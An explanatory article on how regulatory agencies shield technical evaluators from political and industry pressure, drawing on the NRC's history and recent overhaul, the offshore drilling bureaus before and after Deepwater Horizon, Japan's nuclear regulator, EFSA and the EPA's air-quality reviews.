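# Firewalls between technical evaluators and political or industry-facing channels in regulatory agencies

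## What a firewall in a regulatory agency is meant to stop

A regulatory agency is a public body that enforces rules on companies, most often about safety, prices or honest dealing. To apply a safety rule, it must first establish technical facts, such as whether a valve holds, whether a chemical causes tumours, or whether a manufacturer's test data are reliable. A firewall is a rule or structure that stops political leaders and company-facing officials from altering, delaying or suppressing these findings. The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people, are the usual example of what is at stake. Governments now also have to decide how to design firewalls in newer bodies, such as the US Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models.

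### The people involved

Firewalls are meant to protect the work of technical evaluators: the scientists, engineers, reviewers, inspectors and testers who check whether something is safe or does what its maker claims. These evaluators are usually career staff, meaning civil servants hired on merit who keep their jobs when the government changes.

Political appointees, whom the elected government chooses and can usually remove, rank above the technical evaluators. The United States relies heavily on appointees. *How Not to Design Expert Bureaucracy* (Wagner, 2025) puts their number at about 4,000, of whom some 1,200 need Senate confirmation. President Kennedy had 286 such posts to fill, and George W. Bush had 3,361 forty years later.

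An industry liaison is an official or office whose job is to deal with, help or promote the companies the agency oversees. A liaison may be a career official or an appointee. In a small agency, the same person may both answer a company's questions and sign test reports.

Political appointees and industry liaisons both have legitimate roles in an agency. Technical work involves many value choices, and even Wagner, a severe critic of political control over science, thinks publicly accountable managers must engage with them. She also accepts that an agency needs to present a single position. Reiss (2014) argues that close ties with industry give an agency better information, raise compliance and prevent unintended consequences. A firewall that cut all of these ties would shield evaluators from outside influence but leave them less informed.

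### Capture and politicisation

Regulatory capture is the steering of a regulator toward the interests of the industry it oversees and away from the public's. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) apply a stricter standard than most critics do. Their definition, quoted in full in The New Rambler's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, covers only steering that is consistent or repeated and that comes about "by the intent and action of the industry itself". A single lenient decision or an honest mistake does not qualify. In their view, the fact that staff move back and forth between an agency and the firms it oversees makes capture plausible but falls well short of proving it. Later in the book, they add that capture is a matter of degree and has more than one dimension.

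Politicisation is the steering of technical findings or staffing toward the wishes of political leaders. It has a different source from capture and can push a regulator in the opposite direction. An OECD brochure gives the example of electricity prices. Politicians worried about losing votes may press the regulator to refuse a price rise that the operator's costs justify, while the operator may lobby for prices higher than consumers ought to pay.

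Political leaders may even be the ones who push against industry's influence. In Garden-Monheit and Joseph's *Building a More Effective, Responsive Government*, a former official recalls wanting to hear from market participants with little power. Staff, protecting the agency's reputation for neutrality, objected that such outreach was one-sided and that the agency should make the same effort with well-resourced corporations. The official saw this objection as part of a habit that favoured the powerful.

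More often, at least in American health and environmental regulation, political and industry pressure seem to push in the same direction. The Brennan Center's *Proposals for Reform* (2019), written by a bipartisan task force of former officials, lists political interventions in government science in an appendix. Wagner reports that 93 per cent of its sixty examples served industry's interests. Whistleblowers revealed most of them, so the figure can't be treated as a rate for all such interventions. She also cites a 2015 study by Haeder and Yackee of lobbying at the White House office that reviews major regulations. It found that the office made significant changes to rules when industry lobbied unopposed, but not when public interest groups did. That comparison is better evidence, though it concerns the text of regulations rather than test results.

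This difference affects how a firewall should be designed. A firewall that keeps political appointees away from evaluators does not stop a company from influencing them, and it may exclude the one person with the authority to end an overly close relationship between the company and the evaluators. A firewall against companies still lets the minister's office contact evaluators directly.

Motive is also hard to establish from outside, and official definitions help little. Berman, in *Shielding Science*, a 2023 law-review note on firewalls between scientists and appointees, points out that the White House's definition of scientific integrity relied on the phrase "inappropriate influence" without defining it. A workable firewall avoids this problem by restricting acts, so nobody has to prove why an official deleted a sentence if the official had no right to delete it.

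### From the test bench to the public decision

Suppose a product-safety agency tests forty battery packs for electric bicycles by charging them in a 40 °C room, and three catch fire. An official or a company could change that result at seven points, some of them before the test begins.

The earliest interference a firewall is meant to stop is in the choice of what to test. If the agency's director orders tests of new battery packs at room temperature only, nothing burns, and the report is accurate but leaves out how the packs behave when hot. Wagner describes how political managers may start with the result they want and then work with staff on models, datasets and analyses that will produce it.

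The engineer also depends on the manufacturer for samples and data that no one else has, such as battery packs straight off the production line, records of customer returns and the design of the circuit that cuts off the charge. A company that picks the samples itself, or takes five months to answer a request, has already shaped the finding. The dependence is greater under delegation, in which an agency assigns its checking work to employees of the regulated company, because the firm that sells the pack then pays the person testing it.

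Suppose the engineer gets a fair sample and sees the fires. The manufacturer calls the liaison office, and the liaison stops by the laboratory to ask whether 40 °C is realistic. The question may be a good one, but private contact like this leaves nothing for anyone to check later. Wagner notes that officials in the American system need not log conversations at all.

Then somebody edits the draft, changing "caught fire" to "showed thermal events", moving the figure of three in forty to an appendix, and expanding a paragraph on uncertainty to a page. In 2022 a US government task force listed such violations, including downplaying results, exaggerating uncertainty, and changing scientific documents without scientific justification. Wagner reprints the list.

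The report now reaches the head of the agency, who decides not to order a recall. This is an override, a decision by a superior that departs from the evaluators' finding or recommendation. Unlike the quiet edit, it may be entirely proper. A recall is expensive, few packs may have been sold, and a warning label might be enough. The firewall requires that the report still contain the figure of three in forty when the head signs the decision.

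An agency can also withhold or delay a result at the publication stage. Wagner traces how American courts, which once treated factual material as open to disclosure, came to let agencies withhold scientific analyses as part of their internal deliberations. Marking an analysis "draft" helps an agency claim that protection. So the agency can leave the battery report as a draft, or publish it after the summer, when people have already bought the bicycles.

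A firewall is also meant to protect evaluators from career retaliation. Suppose that a year after the battery report, the engineer is reassigned to processing travel claims. The report is unchanged, but everyone in the laboratory has learned that an unwelcome finding can harm a career, and they may write the next report more cautiously. Recruitment can suffer too. Bednar (2025) argues that as presidential control within an agency increases, the agency may struggle to hire expert and experienced employees.

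Berman lists eight tactics of political interference, and most of them fit somewhere along this route. A few do not, including hollowing out an agency and shutting down its enforcement. Protecting findings does not help if nobody is left to make them.

### The kinds of firewall

Each point calls for its own sort of protection, and none of the protections is complete.

| Where the finding can change | Firewall that covers the point | What can still get through |
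|---|---|---|
| Choice of what to test | Structural separation, with a test plan in writing | A smaller budget or a narrower question |
| Access to data | Structural separation, with a legal power to demand data | Gaps in what the company ever recorded |
| Private contact | Contact rules | Pressure that evaluators anticipate without a call |
| Editing | Separation of finding from decision; dissent channel | Changes that evaluators accept to avoid a fight |
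| Override | Separation of finding from decision; dissent channel | An open, reasoned departure from the finding |
| Publication | Publication rules | Release too late to matter |
| The evaluator's career | Job protection | Abolition of the whole office |

Structural separation means placing evaluators in a different office or agency from the people who promote, license or earn revenue from the industry. The battery engineer and the liaison would have different superiors and, ideally, different budgets. This is the most drastic remedy, and the one to which Reiss's point about lost information most applies.

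An agency can separate findings from decisions by recording them in different documents, while evaluators and decision-makers keep working in the same building. The evaluators sign a statement of what they found, and the agency head signs another explaining what the agency will do and why. Readers can then compare the two to see whether the head overrode the evaluators. Wagner observes that many American agencies give their expert staff no separate public report of this kind, so readers cannot tell which parts of a decision came from science and which from politics.

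A contact rule governs who may communicate with an evaluator about a pending matter and how that communication must be recorded. It can ban contact or only require a written record. The OECD's *Corporate Influence in Competition Policymaking* (2025) describes a similar range of remedies for undue corporate influence, from disclosure through institutional safeguards to prohibition, and starts from the premise that corporate engagement is beneficial. For the battery case, it would probably be enough to log the liaison's question about 40 °C in the file with the engineer's answer.

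Publication rules specify what the agency must release, when, and whose permission it needs. Job protection limits the power to dismiss, demote or transfer an evaluator because of a finding. A dissent channel gives evaluators a formal way to record disagreement and have it reviewed. Berman notes that some American agencies' scientific integrity policies already explain how to handle differences of scientific opinion.

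These protections depend on one another. A duty to publish achieves little if an appointee can rewrite the report first, and few people will use a dissent channel if the official they disagree with controls their next posting.

The evidence suggests that outside review of an agency's science needs its own firewall and cannot replace the agency's. Wagner (2015), in *A Place for Agency Expertise*, described how agencies had built up the credibility of their science through repeated public comment, rigorous peer review and invitations to dissent. Her 2025 article is much more pessimistic about the same practices. Industry was the only group taking part in about half of the rulemakings that researchers have studied, and political officials control the choice of peer reviewers.

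### Independence and the final say

A firewall is narrower than full agency independence. An independent agency has legal protection as a whole, typically including a head whom ministers cannot easily dismiss and some control over its own money. This protects its decisions from the government but does not separate its evaluators from the agency's own leadership or liaison office, and the agency can still be influenced by the companies it meets every week. An agency that answers to a minister can still have a good internal firewall. The Regulatory Review's *Searching for Real Regulatory Independence* (2016) makes the related point that a regulator within a ministry can be more independent in practice than one in a separate body.

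An agency's legal status protects it from influence less than it appears to. The OECD finds that influence enters through finance, leadership, staff behaviour and the political cycle. It treats independence as a means to an end and holds that independence must not weaken accountability.

Protecting a finding does not give evaluators the final decision. The Brennan Center's task force says political officials may set research priorities, challenge the experts' methods and weigh the science against economic and other factors, but may not manipulate or suppress research to justify a policy. Wagner agrees that scientists should not have the last word on policy.

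Some opponents think even this concedes too much. Bill Posey, a Republican congressman who voted against a 2019 bill to protect federal scientists, said it would hand power to "unelected, unaccountable, unrecallable bureaucrats". Shapiro (2023) argues that the US Constitution gives the President political control over all executive decision-making, and that Congress cannot take it away by ordinary legislation. Posey's objection is strong against a law that lets engineers order recalls, but much weaker against one that requires the agency to publish the engineers' results unaltered, since the appointee still decides and voters can see on what basis. Shapiro's argument could also apply to the second kind of law if the wording of a test report counts as an executive decision.

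A harder problem is that findings contain judgments. In Wagner's example, even the dose at which a substance seems to cause a certain cancer in mice depends on value judgments about which studies to use and how to weigh them. "Three packs in forty caught fire at 40 °C" is about as close to plain fact as an agency gets, though someone still had to choose 40 °C. Calling the pack unsafe also requires a judgment about how much risk the public should bear. Wagner proposes that the public and policymakers frame the question, and that scientists answer it and disclose their methods, assumptions and uncertainties. This gives elected officials a legitimate part in choosing what to test, but that choice is also where an unwelcome finding is easiest to prevent. A director who must write down the question before testing begins has less room to adjust it to suit the results.

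## Moving safety oversight out of the body that promotes the industry

When the head of an agency is responsible for both an industry's safety and its growth, an engineer's report of a dangerous design puts those two duties in conflict. Structural separation removes the conflict by moving the engineer to an agency whose head is responsible only for safety. The US government did this for nuclear power in the 1970s and for offshore drilling after 2010, and Japan did it for nuclear power after the Fukushima accident. The US government has since reversed much of the offshore split and weakened the nuclear one, without merging the two nuclear agencies.

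### The division of the Atomic Energy Commission

Until 1975 the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated civilian nuclear power in the United States. The staff who checked reactors answered to the same commissioners as the staff who helped develop them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) then took over regulation. According to the NRC, a growing number of critics in the 1960s thought the old commission's rules were too weak on radiation, reactor safety, plant siting and the environment. By 1974 the criticism was so strong that Congress decided to abolish the commission, and supporters of nuclear power agreed with the critics that promotion and regulation belonged in different agencies.

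Supporters of the industry agreed, and they had reason to, since an industry that frightens people gains from a regulator they trust. Some pro-nuclear groups still make this case. ProPublica reported in March 2026 that they had been telling contacts in the Trump administration that an independent regulator helps them keep public support.

President Gerald Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on 11 October 1974. Wellock and Boyle (2025), historians at the NRC and the Department of Energy, report that the NRC and the Energy Research and Development Administration both opened on 19 January 1975, and that the latter became part of the new Department of Energy in October 1977. At the NRC, engineers reviewing reactors now worked for commissioners who had no reactor programme of their own to defend.

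It is hard to say how much the split affected safety, because nobody can compare the NRC's record with what an undivided commission would have achieved. The United States has had no serious nuclear accident since the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, and according to ProPublica many experts credit strict regulation and an intense safety culture. But the Three Mile Island accident happened under the NRC, four years after the split.

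Critics of the NRC judge it by the number of reactors built. In Executive Order 14300, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025), President Trump wrote that the government authorised 133 civilian reactors between 1954 and 1978 that companies went on to complete, and that only two of the reactors the NRC has authorised since then have entered commercial operation. He blamed the agency's fear of remote risks and its hourly fees, which bring in more money the longer a review lasts.

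The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the NRC was already the licensing body for the last three years of the productive period. Other things changed too. Ed Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the industry's safety record, blames cheap natural gas and a lack of finance. *How the NRC lost its independence* (Camacho, 2026) quotes him calling the current overhaul an experiment to find out which explanation is right.

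### The Nuclear Regulatory Commission since 2025

The NRC and the Energy Department remain separate agencies, but the NRC's mission, its rulemaking procedure, its commissioners' job security and the people who sit in on its decisions have changed.

Congress had already changed the NRC's mission slightly in 2024 with the ADVANCE Act, which required the agency to regulate efficiently and not to limit nuclear energy unnecessarily. Executive Order 14300, which Trump signed on 23 May 2025, requires that the mission include "facilitating nuclear power while ensuring reactor safety". The act restrains how the agency regulates, whereas the order adds a second goal, which Congress had taken away from the regulator in 1974. The order also gives the NRC 18 months to make a final decision on any new reactor, enforced by caps on the fees it can recover, and 18 months to rewrite all of its regulations.

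American radiation rules rest on the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that every dose of radiation does harm in proportion to its size. The standard that operators must keep exposure "as low as reasonably achievable" comes from this model. The order instructs the NRC to reconsider both. A President can legitimately ask for that, but the order also declares the model flawed and without a sound scientific basis, so the evaluators began their review of a technical question already knowing the President's answer.

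Significant new rules then go for review to the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, whose dealings with lobbyists Haeder and Yackee studied. Independent agencies such as the NRC were exempt from this review until an executive order of February 2025. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a think tank that supports nuclear power, says they were exempt because rules like the NRC's need specialised expertise, errors can be costly, and swings in policy could damage critical infrastructure and public trust.

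The review has also made the NRC's reasoning harder to see. Under the old procedure, the five commissioners voted on draft and final rules, and the agency published each vote with its reasons (Michigan Public, 2025). Now they vote in a closed session and send the rule to the White House, which has up to 90 days to review it. Camacho reports that drafts become public only once the NRC and the White House agree. Readers can no longer compare the published version with an earlier one to see whether the White House changed a safety requirement.

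When Senator Ed Markey asked David Wright, then the NRC's chair, whether the White House could change the agency's rules and decisions, Wright said he wasn't certain, according to E&E News' *Takeaways from the big Senate NRC hearing*. The NRC later told Camacho that the President decides if the two sides cannot agree.

The review applies to rules and guidance, so most engineering judgments about a particular plant should never reach it. But the line between rules and individual judgments isn't clear. Camacho found that the White House had already reviewed certificates for casks that store spent fuel, and each certificate is close to a judgment on a single product.

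Review dates are public even where drafts are not. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) Tracker* (2026) puts the average review at 70 days as of 1 September 2026. That figure appears to include four rules still under review, including one on credit ratings that had been waiting 358 days. The twenty completed reviews average 63 days. Early reviews were slow. One, of a rule on fusion machines, took 211 days, although Camacho reports that the commissioners had been ready to publish the rule two months before the review began. Reviews that began in 2026 and have finished took between 11 and 104 days. The delay has shrunk, but outsiders can't tell from these dates whether the White House left the technical content alone.

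The commissioners who vote on these rules also have less job security than before. On 13 June 2025 the White House dismissed Commissioner Christopher Hanson, a Democrat, in an e-mail that gave no reason. No president had fired an NRC commissioner before. In NPR's *President Trump fires a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025), a White House spokeswoman said that organisations work better "when leaders are rowing in the same direction". Hanson called the dismissal illegal. That September the two remaining Democratic commissioners told a Senate committee that Trump might fire them at any time if they crossed him, including over safety rules. Commissioners who believe this may soften their positions without being asked to.

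Energy Department officials have helped steer the NRC, which Congress had separated from the department's predecessor. A steering committee oversees the NRC's reorganisation and proposes changes to its rules. Its members include Seth Cohen, an Energy Department lawyer, and David Taggart, who moved from the department to become the NRC's general counsel. At a meeting in Idaho in the summer of 2025, Cohen told Energy Department staff to "assume the NRC is going to do whatever we tell the NRC to do", according to records ProPublica reviewed. He also handed out hats from Valar Atomics, a reactor startup, to NRC staff who were supposed to monitor such companies. The NRC's ethics officials warned him that this probably broke conflict-of-interest rules.

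Some of the evidence about this influence is disputed. Wright told senators that he had rejected the idea when Cohen said the NRC would more or less "rubber-stamp" designs that the Energy and Defense departments had approved. Another person familiar with the meeting told Camacho that Cohen had only proposed that the agencies review designs at the same time. Two Energy Department officials also said that Adam Blake, whom the administration installed at the NRC to carry out its reforms, had never told commissioners how to vote on a specific item. But three current officials told Camacho that the NRC made major decisions only with the consent of the Energy Department or the White House. Their anonymity makes the claim hard to check, but the meeting records and Wright's public testimony lend it some support.

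The agency has also lost many of the people whom a firewall would protect. ProPublica counted 443 departures and 57 arrivals between late January 2025 and mid-February 2026, whereas the NRC had hired nearly 350 people in the last year of the Biden administration. Losses were especially heavy in the reactor and materials safety teams and among staff with ten or more years of experience. Some remaining staff say they are afraid to voice dissent, although the NRC has a formal procedure for it. One official told ProPublica that colleagues "think twice" before raising something the industry or the White House might dislike.

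Outside checks on the staff's work have narrowed as well. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an expert panel dating from 1957, gives the commission a second opinion on safety. According to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026), a rule that the NRC published in November 2026 ends the committee's automatic review of licence renewals and its three-yearly review of the agency's safety research. The committee would also lose its right to propose a new rule and receive an answer within 90 days. The rule is due to take effect in February 2027 unless significant objections arrive. The committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, endorsed the change. The committee may well be more useful if it spends its time on new designs instead of routine renewals, but it will have less power to choose what it examines.

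Another final rule from November 2026 affects people who contest a licence before the NRC's judges. According to the National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026), NRC staff no longer have to produce a hearing file for them, and the rule formally exempts non-public drafts and certain internal communications from disclosure. The exemption largely codifies existing practice, but opponents of a licence will find it harder to learn what the evaluators thought before their superiors settled on a position.

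A company can also start with a different agency. The Energy Department authorises some test reactors itself, under a programme created by Trump's May 2025 orders. NPR's *The Trump administration has secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules* (2026) revealed that the department had rewritten its safety requirements for these reactors without announcing the change. The new requirements dropped the "as low as reasonably achievable" standard. ProPublica adds that the companies saw them before the public did. Energy Secretary Chris Wright then approved the repeal of the standard across his department in January 2026. In a memo that Camacho quotes, he said one purpose was to "advance those discussions" with the NRC about relaxing the NRC's own radiation standards.

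A rule that the NRC finalised in October 2026 lets companies seeking a commercial licence reuse data and analysis from Energy and Defense Department projects, including test results from these reactors. Reusing good data is sensible, and in principle no different from the battery engineer in the earlier example accepting another laboratory's result, but here the test results come from a department that wants the reactors to succeed. Executive Order 14300 had gone further, instructing the NRC to consider only the risks from new uses of a design and not to revisit those the other departments had addressed. The agency says in the final rule, quoted in FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data* (2026), that it will still review every application independently.

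After commenters objected, it also added a passage confirming that the change does not lower any safety standard. Steve Burns, a former NRC chair, told Camacho that the real test will come when the agency has to judge designs that the other departments have already approved.

Ho Nieh, whom Trump made chair in January 2026, rejects the charge of interference. He argues that regulators must license reactors faster to meet soaring demand for power (Acharya, 2026, *‘Independence does not mean isolation’*). The agency has been licensing faster: it issued the first commercial construction permit in nearly a decade to the reactor company TerraPower, months early, and renewed a licence in under twelve months, the quickest renewal ever (Whitehouse, 2026, *Opening Remarks of Ranking Member Whitehouse*).

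Sheldon Whitehouse, a Democratic senator and critic of the administration, credits this record to Congress's earlier reforms, well-prepared applicants and the NRC's experienced staff. If he is right, the agency could speed up without giving up its independence. His list also shows that an agency under political pressure can still do competent work. So far, reporters have mostly documented pressure on commissioners, staff and rules, rather than officials rewriting an engineer's findings about a particular reactor.

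### Japan's regulator inside the industry ministry

Before the 2011 Fukushima accident, Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency was part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which also promoted nuclear power. The agency's inspectors therefore worked under the minister responsible for the industry's growth, much as American reactor reviewers had before 1975.

According to ProPublica's summary, investigators concluded that the cosy relationship between the industry and its regulator was a main cause of the Fukushima accident. That closeness allowed weak safety assessments and projections that overlooked what a major tsunami could do. Kathryn Huff, who ran the US Energy Department's nuclear office under President Biden, goes further, saying that regulatory capture led directly to Fukushima. Closeness alone would not prove her claim under Carpenter and Moss's stricter standard.

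In 2012 Japan replaced the agency with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, outside the industry ministry. This removed the minister's conflict of interest. It could do less about the relationship the investigators described, because the new regulator still depends on the same power companies for much of its information. If the assessments were thin because inspectors trusted the operator too readily, demanding and checking data is as much a part of the remedy as moving the regulator.

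### The Minerals Management Service and Deepwater Horizon

The US Interior Department created the Minerals Management Service in 1982 to manage oil, gas and minerals under federal waters. The service leased tracts of seabed to companies, regulated their drilling and collected the government's share of the proceeds. One programme handled leasing and drilling oversight, with most of its staff working on the Gulf of Mexico. The other, based mainly in Colorado, collected the money and sometimes took payment in oil or gas, which it then sold. The heads of both programmes reported to the same director.

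In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 workers, and about 4.9 million barrels of oil flowed into the Gulf. A month later Interior Secretary Ken Salazar ordered the Minerals Management Service split up. The Regulatory Review quotes him as explaining that the service had "three distinct and conflicting missions".

By late 2011 three bodies had replaced the Minerals Management Service. The Office of Natural Resources Revenue collected the revenue, the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management handled leasing and environmental review, and the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement oversaw the rigs. All three stayed inside the Interior Department. This separation was weaker than the one in nuclear regulation, since a secretary who wanted more drilling still had authority over the safety bureau.

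Salazar acted before the federal commission on the spill had reported, but its findings later supported his decision. *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization* (2026), from Rep. Jared Huffman's office, reports that the commission found in 2011 that giving leasing and safety to the same office had caused "internal tensions and a confusion of goals". The commission believed this made the service less effective and more vulnerable to outside pressure.

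### Carrigan's case against blaming the structure

Christopher Carrigan, a public policy scholar, thinks this diagnosis is mostly wrong. His book *Structured to Fail?* (2017) examines the claim that competing missions ruined three regulators: the Minerals Management Service, the US Federal Reserve before the financial crisis, and Japan's nuclear safety agency. He argues that conflicting mandates were not the main cause of the offshore failure, and that splitting an agency makes it harder to coordinate work that belongs together. A Cato Institute review praises the book's quantitative approach and describes it as rare in the study of regulatory failure. Some comparison with other agencies is necessary, because these three cases don't show how many agencies combine missions without having a disaster.

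The old service's structure gives his argument some support. The revenue staff worked in a separate programme, mostly in another part of the country, and their reporting line joined that of the safety staff only at the top of the organisation. An inspector in Louisiana did not have to bring in royalties. If collecting money had corrupted safety work, one would expect the two jobs to have been closer together.

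Another explanation is political. *Why Agencies Fail*, a commentary that draws on an interview with the former head of the service's Gulf office, argues that the service issued permits quickly because members of Congress from the Gulf region expected it to. A separate safety bureau would have faced the same members of Congress, with the same power over its budget.

Splitting a regulator into separate bureaus makes coordination harder. Before a company drills offshore, staff must evaluate the resources under the seabed and review the likely environmental effects. The staff who then judge whether the drilling is safe need much of the same knowledge about the site. In a single bureau they can ask a colleague, but with two they may have to make a formal request. Each bureau also needs its own managers and computer systems.

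The commission's finding is the best reply to Carrigan because it concerns leasing and safety, which were in the same programme. The distance between the revenue office and the rigs therefore does not answer it. Political pressure does not rule out a structural cause either. A director with two missions can satisfy an impatient senator by favouring one and still claim to be doing the job. Making a director responsible only for safety removes that excuse and makes weak decisions easier for others to spot. Carrigan's objection thus seems strong against the idea that royalties caused the disaster, but weaker against the idea that officials eager to lease were slow to say no.

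*Structuring Regulators* (Carrigan and Poole, 2015) starts from the premise that organisational choices can affect how regulators perform. The disagreement is about how much separating safety oversight from industry promotion achieves, and whether the benefits outweigh what the two bodies lose by working apart.

### Rejoining the offshore bureaus

The Interior Department has now chosen coordination over separation. On 10 July 2026, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum signed an order merging the leasing and safety bureaus into a new Marine Minerals Administration. Stevenson (2026) reported in *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger* that former investigators of the spill had warned of trouble for safety and environmental oversight.

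The Interior Department explains the merger in its order, *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*. The two bureaus had duplicate executives, administrators and computer systems, although their workforces overlapped and their regional offices shared locations. They oversaw nearly 2,000 leases and 1,300 offshore structures, and carried out about 12,000 inspections a year. The department argues that a single bureau could send its experts where they are most needed. It also expects the merger to advance the administration's "energy dominance" agenda, the kind of goal the 2011 split was meant to keep away from inspectors.

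The department keeps revenue collection in a separate office, under a different assistant secretary, to avoid future conflicts of interest. It sees no need to separate leasing and safety in the same way, because reviews of Deepwater Horizon traced the root causes mainly to failures by companies and not to the organisation of the old service. This reasoning is incomplete because companies drill the wells, so a company's failure will be the direct cause of almost any blowout. A regulator's job is to catch the failure in time, and its structure may affect how well it does that.

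The order also cites reforms that remain in force, including stricter standards for blowout preventers (the valves that seal a well in an emergency), mandatory safety management systems and independent third-party checks. These may matter more than which bureau employs the inspectors. Because the new rules and the split came in the same period, it is difficult to tell which improved safety, and the merger's opponents can't simply credit the split for the improvement.

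Two senior Democrats, Senator Martin Heinrich and Representative Jared Huffman, asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to investigate whether the merger would collapse the "firewall" between development and safety oversight. They also objected to the merger's timing, since the administration has proposed cutting the two bureaus' combined staff by 20 per cent while adding the leasing of seabed minerals to their work. Burgum told Congress that he wanted more inspectors and would save on communications, computing and personnel staff. The commission's lead investigator called the plan "exceedingly reckless", but Walter Cruickshank, who regulated offshore energy for many years, thinks the merged agency could still focus on safety if the department designs it properly.

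The new bureau's director has nine months from the order to settle its structure, including clear internal lines of authority for safety and environmental enforcement, and must report to the secretary within a year on improvements to inspections. If the safety staff get their own chief, a protected budget and the right to publish their findings, much of the old separation could survive inside one bureau. But the director who signs the leases will still be their superior, and can change the lines of authority without Congress's approval.

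## Separating the scientific assessment from the policy decision: environment and food

The merged offshore bureau puts its evaluators and decision-makers under one director. Environmental and food regulators have long worked this way, and many protect the science by dividing the work into two steps. Scientists first estimate how dangerous something is, which is called risk assessment. Officials then decide what to do about it, which is called risk management, and they may weigh cost, fairness and practicality as well as the danger.

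Suppose a solvent turns up in a city's drinking water. In a laboratory, 50 rats received 100 units of it a day, and 10 of them developed tumours that unexposed rats did not. People in the city drink 0.1 units a day. If the risk falls in proportion to the dose, the rats' 20 per cent risk becomes 0.02 per cent for people, or 200 extra cancers in a city of a million. If the body repairs the damage at any dose below one unit, there are no extra cancers. The experiment can't show which assumption is right, because detecting a risk that small would take many thousands of rats.

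Whether 200 cancers justify a new treatment plant is a question for risk management. But someone had to choose a straight-line or threshold model before estimating the number of cancers, and that choice is part of the risk assessment.

### The Red Book

In 1983 a committee of the US National Research Council, which advises the government on science, published *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government*, better known as the Red Book. The committee had been asked how agencies should organise decisions that mix science and policy. According to *Deregulation Using Stealth “Science” Strategies* (McGarity and Wagner, 2019), it wanted agencies to treat risk assessment and risk management as distinct steps and complete a full written assessment before deciding whether to regulate.

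The committee argued that without such a document, outsiders struggle to understand how an agency judged the risk, and a panel of scientific reviewers has nothing to review. It said the document should also name each "inference option", such as the straight line in the solvent example, and explain why the scientists chose it. The committee thought this would make it harder for policy preferences to influence the science unnoticed.

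The committee did not want to move the assessors to a separate institution because it feared this would disrupt the communication that scientists and regulators need. Assessors who never meet the regulators may spend two years studying the solvent's effect on fish when the city needs to know its effect on infants. The Red Book therefore places the firewall between two documents. Under this model, as Wagner, Fisher and Pascual (2018) describe it, policy-makers may accept the scientists' synthesis, ignore it, reinterpret it or rerun parts of the analysis.

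### Europe's separate assessor

The European Union separated the two functions by institution. Its general food law, Regulation 178/2002, created the European Food Safety Authority after the mad cow crisis had damaged public trust in what officials said about the safety of beef. The authority assesses risks and publishes its opinions, including minority opinions. The European Commission then decides what to allow, usually after a vote by the member states. The Commission must take the authority's opinion into account, but it may also consider other legitimate factors and take precautions where the science is uncertain.

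This arrangement lets politicians refuse a product without disputing the science, though the EU took some time to make full use of it. Several governments wanted to stop farmers from growing genetically modified maize that the authority considered safe. For years they had to claim new evidence of danger, and the authority kept rejecting their claims. Since 2015 a directive has let them ban cultivation for other reasons, such as land use or farm policy.

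In 2015 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified the weedkiller glyphosate as probably carcinogenic to humans. Later that year the European Food Safety Authority concluded that it was unlikely to be. The conclusions differed partly because the authority also relied on unpublished studies that manufacturers had paid for. It refused to release some of these studies in full, and the EU's General Court ruled against it in 2019. Since 2021 companies have had to notify the authority when they commission studies for an application, which makes it harder to withhold an unfavourable result.

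In 2023 the member states could not agree on whether to renew glyphosate's approval, and the Commission renewed it for ten years. The separation of roles at least let the public see which body had judged the risk and which had accepted it. But it had done little to reduce the assessors' dependence on company data, a weakness that also remained in Japan after its nuclear regulator left the industry ministry. The Commission also keeps some influence over the authority, because it draws up the list of candidates from which the authority's board picks the executive director.

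### How the EPA sets an air-quality standard

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) both assesses the science and makes the policy decision. It separates the two most carefully when setting national limits on common air pollutants, such as fine soot. The EPA's administrator, a political appointee, must choose a limit that protects public health with an adequate margin of safety, and may not consider the cost.

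Judges did much to shape this process. As Wagner and colleagues recount, an ad hoc committee of experts from universities, industry and government recommended the first standards in the early 1970s. EPA staff later took over the analysis, and courts overturned standards when the agency failed to explain its science. Continuing lawsuits led the EPA to restructure the process in 2006. McGarity and Wagner regard the process as one of the agency's most successful programmes and as proof that an agency can have an internal firewall.

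A review begins with planning, when the agency holds a workshop for interested parties and takes public comments on the questions its scientists will answer. Policy staff and political appointees may properly take part at this stage, since the questions depend partly on what the administrator has to decide.

The scientists then search the literature, judge how strong the evidence is for each health effect, and write a science assessment. Another report estimates how many people breathe the pollutant and what harm it does them under several scenarios. As of 2018, political officials could have no private contact with staff during this work and could meet the scientists only on the record.

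Career staff then write the policy assessment, in which they turn the evidence into options for the administrator. They might say that the studies support a limit anywhere between 8 and 12 micrograms per cubic metre, and explain what each choice assumes. Despite its name, this is still a staff document. The agency publishes each report separately, and outside scientists and the public can comment on it.

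The outside scientists belong to the Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee, which Congress established in the Clean Air Act. They can tell the administrator that the staff have misread a study, or recommend a limit themselves. The administrator then proposes a standard, the White House reviews it, the public comments on it, and the administrator makes the final decision. An administrator who departs from the committee's advice has to explain why.

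In January 2020, EPA staff concluded that the evidence gave reason to doubt the existing annual soot limit of 12 micrograms. Most of the advisory committee wanted to keep the limit, and the administrator kept it that December. A new administrator lowered it to 9 in 2024, relying on much of the same science and an update to it. Because the science assessment was separate from the policy decision, the limit could change with the government without anyone rewriting the assessment, and readers could check both decisions against it.

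### Who picks the reviewers

The advisory committee is the weakest part of this design because the administrator, an appointee who cannot edit the staff's report, can still choose the committee members who will criticise it.

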